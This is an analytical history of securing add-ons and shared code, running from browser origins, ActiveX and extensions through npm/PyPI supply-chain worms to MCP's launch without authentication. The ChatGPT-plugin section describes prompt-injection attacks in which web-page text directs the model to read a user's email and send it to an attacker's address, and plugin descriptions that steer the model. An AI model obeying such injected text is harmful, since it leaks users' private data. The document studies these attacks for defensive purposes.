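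Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) is a useful comparison because it arose under the same policy, but for years each website had to prevent it for itself. Twelve years after Navigator 2.0, Zeller and Felten were still finding CSRF vulnerabilities at a bank and a major newspaper. In 2020, Chrome began applying SameSite protection to most cookies that didn't specify a SameSite setting, which protected many sites whose developers had never heard of the problem. The comparison isn't perfect, since CSRF is harder to notice than a script that reads private files, and far fewer people were writing about it. Netscape also acted while the web was small, when a change would break fewer existing pages.

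The rule was also simple to enforce. A browser has the address of every document it fetches, so it can label each one with an origin and compare labels without judging whether the content is malicious. For `http` pages, the labels are reliable only if the DNS returns the correct address. The browser must also treat each file as the type the server declares. Some browsers used to guess the type instead, which could let an attacker upload a file as an image and have the browser run it as a web page.

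Netscape also experimented with a finer kind of label, called data tainting. A script could read private data from another server, but the browser marked each value with its source and applied the same mark to anything the script derived from it. If the script tried to send marked data to a server other than its source, the browser asked the user for permission. A script could also copy information without copying the value itself, by testing whether a private value was true and setting a new variable to match, so the browser had to mark the whole script. Users who turned the system on received many permission requests. Netscape left it off by default in Navigator 3.0 and removed it from the next version of JavaScript.

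Labelling whole documents by origin was crude, but it worked because browsers could keep them separate. An agent's host can also identify which server returned each piece of text, but the model processes all the text together, so its next action can't be assigned to a single origin.

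## ActiveX, browser extensions and chatbot plugins: outside code in a trusted host, 1996–2024

The same-origin policy keeps websites apart, but people also install add-ons that work inside the browser with more power than any website. An add-on is outside code, or an outside service, that extends a program its user already trusts. Microsoft's ActiveX, browser extensions and the plugins for OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT were all add-ons, and the companies behind them tried to make them safe with signatures, permissions, reviews and isolation. None of these measures could establish that an add-on was harmless, but the more useful ones limited the damage a harmful add-on could do.

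### ActiveX and the limits of a signature

Microsoft launched ActiveX in 1996 to let web pages include small programs called controls. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, when Internet Explorer reached a page with a control, it downloaded the control, loaded it into the browser's own memory and ran it. A control written in a language such as C++ ran directly on the processor with all the user's rights, so it could search the hard disk or turn off the computer. Java applets, a rival technology, ran in a restricted environment, or sandbox, that kept them away from the user's files.

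Microsoft's safeguard for controls was a system of digital signatures called Authenticode. A publisher signed its control with a certificate from a company such as VeriSign, which vouched for the publisher's identity. Internet Explorer then checked who had signed the code and whether anyone had altered it since, but nobody examined what the code did. In the launch announcement from Microsoft (1996), a product manager at another software company fairly described what a signature offers, saying that users could now "feel confident about where the software came from".

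Fred McLain, a programmer in the Seattle area, showed that a signed ActiveX control could still be unsafe. According to Microsoft's *What Is the Exploder Control and How Does It Relate to Authenticode?* (1996), he posted a control called Exploder in June 1996 and had signed it with a VeriSign certificate by late August. Exploder waited ten seconds, shut down Windows 95 and switched off the computer. Microsoft conceded that Authenticode "doesn't verify that software is free of bugs and malicious intent", but expected publishers to behave better once users could trace them.

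After several weeks of argument, VeriSign revoked McLain's certificate. Internet Explorer 3.0 couldn't check for revoked certificates, so Exploder kept working until users installed version 3.0.1. O'Reilly reports that supporters of ActiveX thought the system had worked, because VeriSign had disowned a hostile publisher. Opponents replied that a less honest programmer would have quietly planted a virus. The opponents had the better argument, because revocation comes only after the first users have been harmed, and Internet Explorer checked signatures only at download, so a control already on the disk kept its unrestricted access.

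In January 1997, the Chaos Computer Club, a hacker group in Hamburg, showed on German television how an ActiveX control could steal money. Its magazine, *Die Datenschleuder* (1997), describes a control that added a payment to the list in Quicken, a personal finance program, while the user looked at a colourful web page. Quicken would send the payment the next time the user logged in to the bank. The thief therefore needed neither the PIN nor the one-time transaction number, according to a Berlin newspaper report relayed in Weber-Wulff's *Electronic Funds Transfer without stealing PIN/TAN* (1997).

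Because this control was unsigned, the demonstration doesn't show that signatures fail. Microsoft said Internet Explorer 3.0 refused unsigned code unless someone had lowered its security setting. But Wingfield (1997), in *ActiveX used as hacking tool*, noted that users who were lazy or tired of the warnings could easily accept such a control. American Banker's *Internet Banking Hits Another Security Snag* reported that a Microsoft manager advised people not to run anonymous code and that the company opened a website with security advice. Avoiding anonymous code would not have protected anyone from Exploder, which carried its author's name.

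A signature could also name the wrong person. Microsoft reported in a security bulletin that in January 2001 VeriSign had issued two certificates in the name "Microsoft Corporation" to someone who falsely claimed to work there.

Controls from honest publishers also caused security problems. A web page could call the functions of a control already on the computer if the control's developer had marked it "safe for scripting". Developers judged the safety of their own controls, and if they were wrong, any malicious page could misuse the control. Johns (1996) introduced developers to these marks in *Signing and Marking ActiveX Controls*, and complained in the heading about "all those security dialog boxes".

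Microsoft added several restrictions over the years. Security zones, which Microsoft (1997) announced the following June, applied different rules to a company's own network and the public internet, and administrators could choose which publishers' controls would run. Microsoft blocked controls found to be dangerous with the kill bit, a Windows setting that stops Internet Explorer from loading a control with a particular identifier, and distributed kill bits in its security updates. A kill bit worked even when the control's signature was valid, and it prevented a malicious page from reinstalling an old, flawed version. But each kill bit covered only one control, and Microsoft could issue it only after someone had found the flaw.

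Microsoft left ActiveX out of its Edge browser, released in 2015, and ended support for Internet Explorer on most versions of Windows 10 in 2022. It took so long to withdraw ActiveX partly because many organizations depended on it. South Korean banks, for example, had required ActiveX controls for years. Edge still has a compatibility mode that can run these controls on old business sites.

### Browser extensions and the permissions they declare

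Extensions add functions to the browser, such as blocking advertisements or storing passwords. Early Firefox extensions had the user's full rights and could read or write any file and start other programs. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular extensions and found that 22 (88%) did not need all the rights they had. The paper was mainly concerned with honest developers who wrote faulty code. For instance, an extension that displays news headlines might run a script that a malicious site had hidden in a headline, giving the script the extension's rights.

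Google built Chrome's extension system, introduced in 2009, to limit this damage. Developers must declare which websites and browser functions their extension needs, and Chrome blocks access to the rest. The part of an extension that touches web pages has few powers and must send requests to a more privileged part. *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* (Boodman, 2010) also describes "isolated worlds", which let an extension and a web page change the same document without accessing each other's program objects.

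These measures did not make the extensions' code itself secure. Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) reviewed 100 Chrome extensions in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, and *Protecting Sensitive Data in Web Browsers with ScriptPolice* reports that they found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Chrome's designers expected extensions to have flaws and tried to make each flaw less useful to an attacker, so the count alone is weak evidence about the design.

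Permissions protect users less well against a dishonest developer. An advertisement blocker needs to read and change nearly every page, and so does a program that steals passwords. Once the user grants that access, the browser can't distinguish the two purposes. Google therefore also reviews extensions before they appear in its Chrome Web Store, but reviewers can miss malicious code. *CrossFire* (2016) showed that a malicious Firefox extension could use the capabilities of a legitimate one on the same computer, so it needed no suspicious calls of its own.

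Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had offered developers a safer toolkit, but using it meant rewriting their extensions, and few did. In 2017 Firefox stopped running extensions built the old way. The change became standard when the browser enforced it for everyone, as with the browser makers' earlier rule on origins.

Automatic updates created another security gap. Chrome installs new versions of an extension without asking the user again unless the new version needs permissions that carry a further warning. This gets fixes to users quickly, but it also extends their original trust to every later version and owner. The developer of The Great Suspender, a popular extension that saved memory by pausing unused tabs, sold it in 2020, and Google removed it as malware in 2021.

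An attacker can also take over an extension without buying it. In December 2024, an employee of the security company Cyberhaven followed a link in a phishing email and, on Google's real login page, authorized a malicious application to manage the company's extensions. Because the application gained access through OAuth, the attacker didn't need the employee's password. The attacker uploaded an altered version of Cyberhaven's extension, which passed the store's review, and Chrome delivered it to users automatically. The altered extension collected login cookies, mainly for Facebook advertising accounts, and stayed available for about a day.

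Google was by then phasing in Manifest V3, a new format for extensions. Extensions that use it cannot run code fetched from a server after review, and most can no longer intercept and block web traffic directly. Instead, they give the browser a list of blocking rules, an approach that developers of ad blockers criticized as less flexible. The ban on fetched code makes review more meaningful, but it would not stop an attacker with publishing rights who puts malicious code in the update itself.

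### ChatGPT plugins and instructions in plain language

OpenAI introduced plugins in March 2023, 20 months before Anthropic released MCP. A plugin was a web service on its developer's server, and none of its code ran on the user's computer. The developer supplied a short file containing one description of the plugin for people and another for the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explains that ChatGPT gave the model each enabled plugin's documentation as part of the conversation. MCP hosts later did much the same with tool descriptions.

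Before the launch, OpenAI's testers found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. The company reviewed each plugin and required user confirmation for requests that might change data. It also said it would remove plugins that changed after approval, but a developer could alter the code on their own server without OpenAI seeing it.

In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) studied the 268 plugins in the store on June 6, 2023, and a few later ones. They read each plugin's files, listed the ways it might cause harm, and installed and tried the suspicious ones. They found 35 plugins that could harvest users' data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account with another service, and 14 that could capture requests on a whole topic. These figures count risky capabilities, some of which may be due to poor design, and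 the researchers did not confirm any malicious intent. One plugin for managing servers, ChatSSHPlug, asked users for their passwords or private keys.

Two of their cases show how a plugin's description could steer the model. The description for AMZPRO, which helped people write product listings for Amazon, instructed ChatGPT to reply only in English. When the plugin was enabled but not used, ChatGPT still answered an Urdu request in English. Expedia's description told ChatGPT to "ALWAYS" use its plugin for travel questions. When the researchers enabled Expedia along with two competitors, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. Neither instruction seems malicious, but an attacker could have steered ChatGPT the same way.

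The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could steal a ChatGPT user's data without supplying a plugin. In the attack he describes in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, a user asks ChatGPT to read a web page through a browsing plugin called WebPilot. The page contains instructions to find the user's latest email, which the model does through a plugin from the automation company Zapier. The model then summarizes the email in 20 words, adds the summary to the end of a web address that the attacker controls, and has WebPilot open that address. The attacker can then read the summary in the server's records. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration of its kind that he had seen.

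Rehberger called this "cross-plugin request forgery", after cross-site request forgery in browsers. In the browser attack, the attacker usually can't read the reply, whereas ChatGPT could read private data through one plugin and send it out through another.

Zapier responded quickly by requiring users to confirm actions while logged in to Zapier itself. A confirmation link in the chat would not have been enough, because ChatGPT could have followed injected instructions to open it. OpenAI left this kind of protection to individual plugins. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* counted 51 that used OAuth among 445 approved plugins. In a small sample, Rehberger found several more plugins with the same weakness.

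One of them, Chat with Code, could make a user's private code on GitHub public. After another user reported that ChatGPT had posted to GitHub unprompted, OpenAI removed the plugin for failing to ask for confirmation, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*. Other vulnerable plugins stayed in the store. When Iqbal and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI thanked them but said the issues posed no security risk to the platform.

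### Why OpenAI withdrew plugins

OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on March 19, 2024, and ended existing ones on April 9, according to its forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*. It attributed the decision to the popularity of GPTs, customized versions of ChatGPT that anyone could build. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes the company as saying that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins and included improvements users had requested. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said that plugins lacked "product market fit". None of these statements mentions security, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that OpenAI judged the design unsafe.

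Part of the design also survived. GPTs could connect to outside services through "actions", which Iqbal and colleagues describe as structurally similar to plugins. Users could no longer freely combine plugins from different developers in one conversation, which probably removed some opportunities for attack. But ChatGPT later gained connectors to services such as Gmail and GitHub, and in September 2025 a researcher reported that prompt injection could make it leak data from them. OpenAI fixed that flaw in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

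### What each remedy stopped and missed

| Remedy | What it stopped | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Altered code and most false names | Harmful code from a publisher with a valid certificate |
| Permissions | Access that the add-on had not declared | Misuse of access that the user had granted |
| Review | Some openly harmful add-ons | Hidden harm, and changes on a developer's server |
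| Sandboxing | Direct access to files and other programs | Harm through whatever the sandbox let in or out |
| Removal | Further use of an add-on known to be bad | Damage before discovery, and similar add-ons |

Unlike signing and review, sandboxing and permissions work without anyone first recognizing that an add-on is malicious. Java applets could not do what Exploder did, no matter who had signed them. But these limits make add-ons less useful, since an add-on that can't reach the user's files or accounts can't do much with them. Microsoft gave this as its reason for offering signed controls alongside sandboxed applets.

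ChatGPT plugins showed a limit of ordinary sandboxing. Their code ran on separate servers and couldn't touch the user's machine, but text from one plugin could direct the use of another because both sent text to the same model. Iqbal and colleagues propose running each plugin in its own sandbox, much as browsers isolate sites, with a defined protocol for passing information between plugins. That would probably have contained AMZPRO's instruction about English. It's less clear how the design would handle a request to read a web page and email a colleague about it, because that task requires text to pass between plugins.

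Zapier dealt with this case by showing the user the action before it happened, in a confirmation step the model could not control. But people who see too many prompts stop reading them, as Wingfield saw with ActiveX warnings. Confirmation therefore probably works best for a few serious actions, such as sending money or making private files public.

How easily outside code can be removed depends on who controls the host. OpenAI could close its plugin store about a year after launch because every plugin ran through OpenAI's service and there were only about 1,000. Microsoft took 19 years to release a browser without ActiveX. Like an ActiveX control, a local MCP server ordinarily runs with the user's permissions, but many companies make MCP hosts, so no single company can withdraw it.

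## Package registries: attacks on shared code and their remedies, 2016–2026

Programmers install strangers' code far more often than browser users do. Most of it comes from package registries, public catalogues of reusable software such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Each registry has a single operator that can remove a package or change the publishing rules for everyone. This makes a registry easier to fix than email, but its operator still has to decide to act, and attackers have found ways around several of the fixes.

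### How a package reaches a computer

Anyone can open an account and publish a package under an unused name. When a developer types a short command, such as `pip install` followed by the name, a program called a package manager downloads and installs the package. In *Dependency Confusion* (2021), the security researcher Alex Birsan wrote that he was fascinated by "the level of trust we put in a simple command like this one".

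Most packages depend on others, which often have dependencies of their own. The package manager fetches them all, so a developer who asks for one package may receive hundreds from people they have never heard of. Many projects also accept any compatible newer version, so a new release can reach them without anyone choosing it.

Package registries, like early mail servers, operate on trust by default. A package can include an install script, a set of commands that runs during installation, for example to compile a component. The script runs with the permissions of whoever started the installation, so malicious code in it can cause harm even if the developer never uses the package.

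### Look-alikes, handovers and name clashes

Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, tested how often developers install the wrong package by mistake. According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, he uploaded packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems with names resembling those of 214 popular packages. A developer who typed `reqeusts` instead of `requests` could get an impostor's code. Between November 2015 and January 2016, 17,289 computers ran his code 45,334 times. About half of the confirmed installations had administrator rights. *Typosquatting in package repositories* (Edge, 2016) notes that package managers often require such rights.

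Typing a package's name correctly doesn't help if an attacker has taken control of the package. In 2018 a newcomer called right9ctrl made useful contributions to event-stream, a popular npm package, and its author eventually handed over the project. CNCF's *The event-stream vulnerability* explains that on September 4 the new owner released a version that depended on flatmap-stream, a package created for the attack. The flatmap-stream source files on GitHub, where programmers share code, looked harmless, but the version on npm contained hidden code for stealing bitcoin.

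The odd dependency went unnoticed for two and a half months, until a user spotted it on November 20, according to the security company Snyk. By then, developers had downloaded the malicious package about 8 million times, according to Grander and Tal's *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*. Most of those downloads probably did no harm, because the code targeted a single bitcoin wallet app.

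Birsan's own attack, published in 2021, worked without a typing error or a gullible maintainer. Many companies keep private packages in an internal registry. According to bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021), a summary of his work, Birsan found the names of some of PayPal's private packages in a file the company had made public. He then published packages with the same names and higher version numbers on the public registry. Some package managers check both registries and install the highest version, as Willison (2021) noted in *10th February 2021*, so they installed Birsan's code instead of the company's.

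CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack* lists Apple, Microsoft and Tesla among the companies the researcher reached. The companies paid him over $130,000 in rewards. Companies can prevent the attack by reserving the names of their internal packages on the public registry or by telling the package manager which registry to use for each package, but every company has to do this for itself. In May 2026, Microsoft was still finding malicious npm packages that imitated companies' internal ones (Microsoft, 2026).

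### Shai-Hulud and its successors

In September 2025, self-copying malware called Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. The worm searched each infected computer for passwords and other credentials, including npm tokens, which let a program publish packages without the owner logging in. According to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, it listed every package a token could publish, added its own code to each one, and published the results as new versions. Developers who installed those versions then became sources of infection.

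The worm returned in November and December with code that could wipe data. ReversingLabs' *RL SSCS Report 2026* reports that it affected nearly 1,000 packages over two campaigns in 2025.

Another wave came in May 2026, when attackers used one maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, most of them in the @antv family of charting tools. The worm also used stolen GitHub credentials to create public repositories under its victims' accounts, where it stored their data. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) reports more than 2,500 of these repositories. A variant called ChainDrop followed in August. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, counted over 400 affected packages, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*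 put the number at more than 1,300. The two billion installs in Muncaster's title are the packages' normal monthly traffic, not a count of infected computers.

### Which remedies are compulsory

Registries and their users have adopted several remedies, but few are compulsory.

| Remedy | How it works | Status by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | The publisher needs a code or device as well as a password | PyPI: compulsory for all publishers since January 2024. npm: compulsory for maintainers of the most-used packages since 2022 |
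| End of permanent tokens | A stolen token stops working after a set time | npm revoked its old "classic" tokens in December 2025 |
| Trusted publishing | An approved build system publishes with a credential that lasts minutes | Optional on PyPI since 2023 and on npm since 2025 |
| Signed provenance | A signature shows which source code and build system produced a package | Optional |
| Staged publishing | A person must approve each release before it goes live | Optional on npm since May 2026 |
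| Pinned versions | A project accepts only the exact versions it has recorded | Each project's choice |
| Delayed updates | A project waits before adopting a new release | Three days by default since July 2026 in Dependabot, GitHub's update tool |

Two-factor login stops a thief who has only a password. But a fake login page can pass a one-time code to the real site before the code expires, so GitHub, which owns npm, planned to replace such codes with security keys, according to iTnews' *GitHub acts on npm security after Shai-Hulud worm attack*. Automated publishing is another gap, because a build system can't enter a code. OffSeq's *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* notes that developers could still create 90-day npm tokens that bypass the second factor, much like the classic tokens they replaced. PyPI had a similar weakness despite its compulsory two-factor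 login. In 2026, attackers released malicious versions of the packages litellm and telnyx after an API token was exposed, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

Trusted publishing replaces the long-lived token with a new credential for each build. The maintainer tells the registry which build process may publish a package, and that process proves its identity each time it runs. The maintainers of TanStack, a popular group of JavaScript packages, had adopted this system and protected all their accounts with two-factor login. Attackers still published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes on May 11, 2026 (InfoQ, 2026).

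The attackers did this by getting their code into TanStack's build system. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and TanStack's system automatically ran a job for each proposal. The job for the attackers' proposal put malicious files in a cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. Eight hours later, a maintainer approved a legitimate change, which started the release process. That process loaded the cached files, and the attackers' code copied the publishing credential from the computer's memory.

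The build system had become a confused deputy. The packages' signed provenance was valid because they had come from TanStack's build system. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* calls this the first documented case of malicious npm packages with valid provenance. Provenance would have helped with event-stream's dependency, whose published code differed from its public source, but it can't show that nobody interfered with a build.

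Trusted publishing has also had a flaw. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reported that an attacker could take over a package by registering a GitHub repository name that its maintainer had abandoned. Researchers at Bloom Security counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, and GitHub said it had fixed the problem.

Pinning versions and delaying updates protect users even when the publisher's defences fail. A project that pins its versions ignores a malicious release until someone updates the pin, and a delay gives others time to find the malware first. Researchers detected a malicious release of the Tensorlake package about 11 minutes after its publication in October 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). A three-day delay would have been more than enough to avoid that release, but it would not have stopped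 the event-stream attack, which went unnoticed for 77 days. Delays therefore work best against worms, which spread quickly and attract attention.

### Fewer attacks or different ones

The best evidence that the remedies reduced attacks comes from PyPI. Open Source For You's *Npm Leads Open Source Security Crisis While Malware And Secret Leaks Climb* reports that the security company ReversingLabs detected 891 malicious packages on PyPI in 2025, down from 1,575 in 2024. Over the same period, ReversingLabs' count for npm more than doubled to 10,819. Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis* (2026) says that ReversingLabs attributes the drop on PyPI to mandatory multi-factor login and trusted publishing.

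This explanation is only partly convincing. Both measures protect existing packages from takeover, but most malicious packages are new ones that attackers publish from their own accounts. Attackers can set up two-factor login too, though doing so for hundreds of accounts takes more work. The decline also may not have lasted. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* found that malware on npm and PyPI grew at similar rates between January and May 2026.

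Security companies' totals are also hard to compare. Endor Labs confirmed 1,241 malicious npm packages in 2025, about a ninth of ReversingLabs' figure for the same registry. Sonatype reported 454,648 new malicious packages across several registries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*.

Counting packages can be misleading because most malicious packages reach few people. The data company Databricks studied roughly 5,400 malicious npm packages published between December 2025 and October 2026. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* reports that hijacked legitimate packages made up 7% of them but over 99% of the recorded download exposure. The download figures were monthly snapshots, so they indicate a package's popularity, not how many people received the malicious version. Even so, preventing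 a few dozen hijackings could matter more than removing thousands of obscure look-alikes.

Databricks' results also suggest that attackers changed their methods. The share of malicious packages that targeted npm tokens peaked at 22% in March 2026 and stayed below 5% from May. In June, attackers used trusted publishing to republish all of one vendor's packages in one day. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack on at least 32 Red Hat packages that month and says it began with an employee's compromised GitHub account. In August, attackers reached the most widely downloaded of the compromised packages through their build systems. The timing fits a move away from stolen tokens after npm revoked the classic ones, but it can't prove that the revocation caused the move.

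In June 2026, GitHub announced that version 12 of npm's package manager would disable install scripts by default. This could block many attacks, since 78% of the hijacked versions in Databricks' study had added or changed such a script. But some attackers had already stopped relying on them. Sonatype's *Q2 2026 Open Source Malware Index* describes a June wave of attacks that hid commands in a file npm uses to compile packages. In July, Microsoft found malicious versions of several AsyncAPI packages that ran when a program loaded them. Shai-Hulud had already compromised one of these packages, @asyncapi/specs, in 2025. Disabling install scripts still forces attackers to wait until someone uses the package, but their code then runs with much the same access.

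### What a registry operator can and cannot do

A registry operator can remove a malicious package from the registry and impose rules on every publisher, whereas no one can delete a forged email from every mailbox or require every network to filter its packets. After the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, GitHub removed over 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads that showed signs of the worm, according to heise online's *After major npm attack*. It also made changes to every affected account, such as revoking the classic tokens. Since June 2026, npm has frozen publishing from high-impact accounts for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to respond to a theft.

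A registry's power to remove users and block packages carries its own risk. On January 6, 2018, npm wrongly removed a user called floatdrop and blocked all 102 of that user's packages. npm's *Incident report* says this disrupted many installations because other software depended on some of the packages.

Few parties have to act to secure a registry, and its operator can refuse those who don't comply. Both conditions also helped browser makers succeed. But npm's operators had the power to refuse for years before they used much of it. GitHub had planned to let trusted publishing spread voluntarily and sped up its plans only after the 2025 attacks. Stricter rules can break maintainers' publishing tools, and many maintainers are volunteers who do the extra work while other people get most of the protection. As with email, the stronger protections came long after the registry was in wide use.

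Even a registry operator that wants to screen packages can't reliably judge them before publication. GitHub scans every version, but npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, and a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly block about 300 of them. A person therefore confirms each detection before GitHub acts. Part of the difficulty is judging intent, because a program that reads credentials may be a legitimate deployment tool, and right9ctrl's early contributions to event-stream were useful.

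By September 2026, npm was holding each release for five to 15 minutes while an automated system checked it. Four packages still got through with a worm file identical to the one from May, according to ITPro's *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. A registry should be able to catch an exact copy of known malware, so this failure is weak evidence about the limits of screening in general.

A registry operator cannot recall packages that people have already installed. When npm removed the event-stream malware, Microsoft still had to block the affected versions in its Azure DevOps service, as it explained in *Blocking malicious versions of event-stream and flatmap-stream packages*. Uninstalling a malicious package may not remove the malware. Akamai found that the May 2026 worm added itself to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and of the editor Visual Studio Code, where it survived the removal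 of the original package. It also left a program running that checked whether the stolen token still worked and erased the victim's home directory if the token had been revoked. Victims therefore had to remove the program before they could safely revoke the token.

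## MCP's launch without authentication and its rapid adoption, 2024–2026

Installing a local Model Context Protocol (MCP) server carries much the same risk as installing a package from npm, since both run with the user's permissions. A remote server also needs a way to verify who is calling it. When Anthropic announced MCP on November 25, 2024, the specification left authentication to each developer.

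### What the first specification required

The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), is dated November 5, 2024. Its firmest rules concern the format and order of messages. Every message must follow JSON-RPC 2.0, an existing standard for calling functions in another program. The client and server must begin with a handshake in which each gives a protocol version, the features it supports, and its name and version number. Neither has to prove that its name is real, just as an email sender in 1982 didn't have to prove that the address in MAIL FROM was theirs.

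MCP's designers wrote that authentication and authorization were "not currently part of the core MCP specification". They were considering ways to add both, and in the meantime clients and servers could negotiate their own schemes. But a private scheme works only if the developers on both sides have agreed on it, and MCP was meant to connect programs whose developers had never met.

The Model Context Protocol text also sets out security principles. Hosts must get the user's consent before they expose data to a server or call a tool. Users must also approve each use of sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model. These rules lack the force of a capitalized MUST, as do their counterparts in the November 2025 specification. The only capitalized requirement among the principles is a SHOULD, which recommends that developers build consent screens and access controls. It appears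 in a sentence that begins "While MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

The sentence is correct about consent, because the host asks the user, and the `tools/call` message that reaches the server looks the same whatever the user answered. HTTP can't keep websites apart either, so browsers do it. MCP's designers similarly made hosts responsible for ensuring that servers cannot read the whole conversation or "see into" one another.

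Unlike consent, authentication is something a protocol can require, by making servers reject any caller without a valid credential. The protocol's limits therefore explain the soft wording on consent, but not the lack of authentication. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2025), the security company IOActive called for mandatory authentication because developers could otherwise omit it and still claim full compliance.

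### Why the designers left out a login

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, engineers at Anthropic, began work on MCP around July 2024. Soria Parra recalls in Latent Space's podcast interview *The Creators of Model Context Protocol* that he was frustrated at copying text back and forth between a code editor and Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat app. He first imagined a small program called "Claude Connect" that would run beside the app. About a month before the release, colleagues tried the protocol at an internal hackathon, and one of them built a server that controlled a 3D printer.

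In Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), Soria Parra explains why he omitted a login. He says the first version was "local only", so the host started each server on the user's computer. A program's permissions depend mainly on whose account it runs under. A server running under the user's account can already read the user's files, so making the host log in to it would protect very little.

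This reasoning works well for a server that handles local files, but less well for one that connects to an online account. A local mail server needs a password or key for the mailbox, and the operating system cannot control what the server does with it. Under the rules that the Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced the following March, local servers should take such credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. The mail service then checks the credentials without involving MCP.

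A login also would not protect the user from a malicious local server. Soria Parra accepts this and compares such servers to npm packages. He suggests that companies keep a list of servers they trust and verify the files before running them.

"Local only" describes early practice better than it describes the specification. According to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*, users at first downloaded servers and ran them on their own machines. But the 2024 specification already defined a way to connect over HTTP to a server that handles many clients, and its architecture diagram shows one server on the internet. The Model Context Protocol page for that version also recommends authentication for all HTTP connections, although the designers may have added this after the launch. They had evidently considered remote servers and still published the specification without a standard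 login.

MCP also launched without authentication because its designers were cautious. They told Latent Space that a mistake in a protocol is almost impossible to undo without breaking the programs that depend on it, so they add only what they are certain about. OAuth was the obvious candidate for a login, but Soria Parra says it was a poor fit. It mostly assumes that services have been set up in advance to work together, whereas any MCP client should be able to connect to any MCP server. The delay is partly excusable because the existing tools needed more adaptation than one might expect.

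However, caution is a poor reason to postpone a compulsory check. Unlike an optional feature, which developers can ignore, a requirement added later breaks every server that doesn't meet it, and there are more such servers each month. The designers could have required remote servers to ask for some credential, such as a key issued by the operator, and worked out the details of OAuth later.

### From one computer to the internet

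Suppose a developer writes an MCP server that runs queries on her company's database. Her chat app launches the server and communicates with it over stdio, so only that app can send it messages. She then moves the server to HTTP so her colleagues can use it. The `tools/call` messages are the same, but can now come from anyone who can reach the server's address. The operating system can't tell the callers apart, because one program running under one account handles all their requests. The server has to identify each caller and decide which tables that person may read, but the 2024 specification offered no standard way to do so.

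IOActive tested a server of this kind, which had a tool for running SQL commands on a database. The testers connected and used the tool without logging in. They concluded that setting the server to listen on the wrong network address would have been enough to expose the whole database to outsiders. IOActive also reported, citing a public directory, that developers had built over 4,800 servers on the 2024 version. Many of these were presumably local servers with no remote callers to check, so the number is a poor measure of how many were exposed.

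Even an MCP server on the user's own computer can be reached from outside if it uses HTTP. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the user opens a page on a malicious site, and the attacker then changes the site's DNS entry to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The host name hasn't changed, so the same-origin policy still lets the page send requests to it and read the replies, but the requests now go to the MCP server on the user's machine. The warning on the Model Context Protocol page requires servers to check the Origin header, which still contains the attacker's host name.

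A related flaw affected MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing servers. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, two parts of the tool communicated without authentication, and a malicious web page could use that connection to take over the whole computer. The user's account was therefore not always a secure boundary, even for software that ran locally.

### How quickly MCP spread

On April 3, 2025, Latent Space reported that OpenAI and Google had announced support for MCP within the previous four weeks. By then Microsoft was maintaining MCP's official C# library. In December, Latent Space's *One Year of MCP* (2025) listed all three companies among the protocol's adopters, as MCP was moving to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation. Earlier that year, MCP's designers had been wary of formal standards bodies, fearing that procedures would slow the project.

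Anthropic launched MCP with a set of sample servers for developers to copy, including one of about 200 lines that gave a model a memory. One of the podcast's hosts thought these examples were partly why the launch succeeded. Requiring a login might have slowed developers down, since Soria Parra says OAuth is the main reason MCP can be difficult to implement. But most early servers ran locally and would not have needed a login, so MCP would probably have lost few early users by requiring one only for remote servers.

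Adoption is usually measured by downloads of the SDKs (software development kits), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) reports 97 million downloads a month for early 2026, along with over 10,000 active servers. In July, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. MCP's own release announcement gave a somewhat higher figure.

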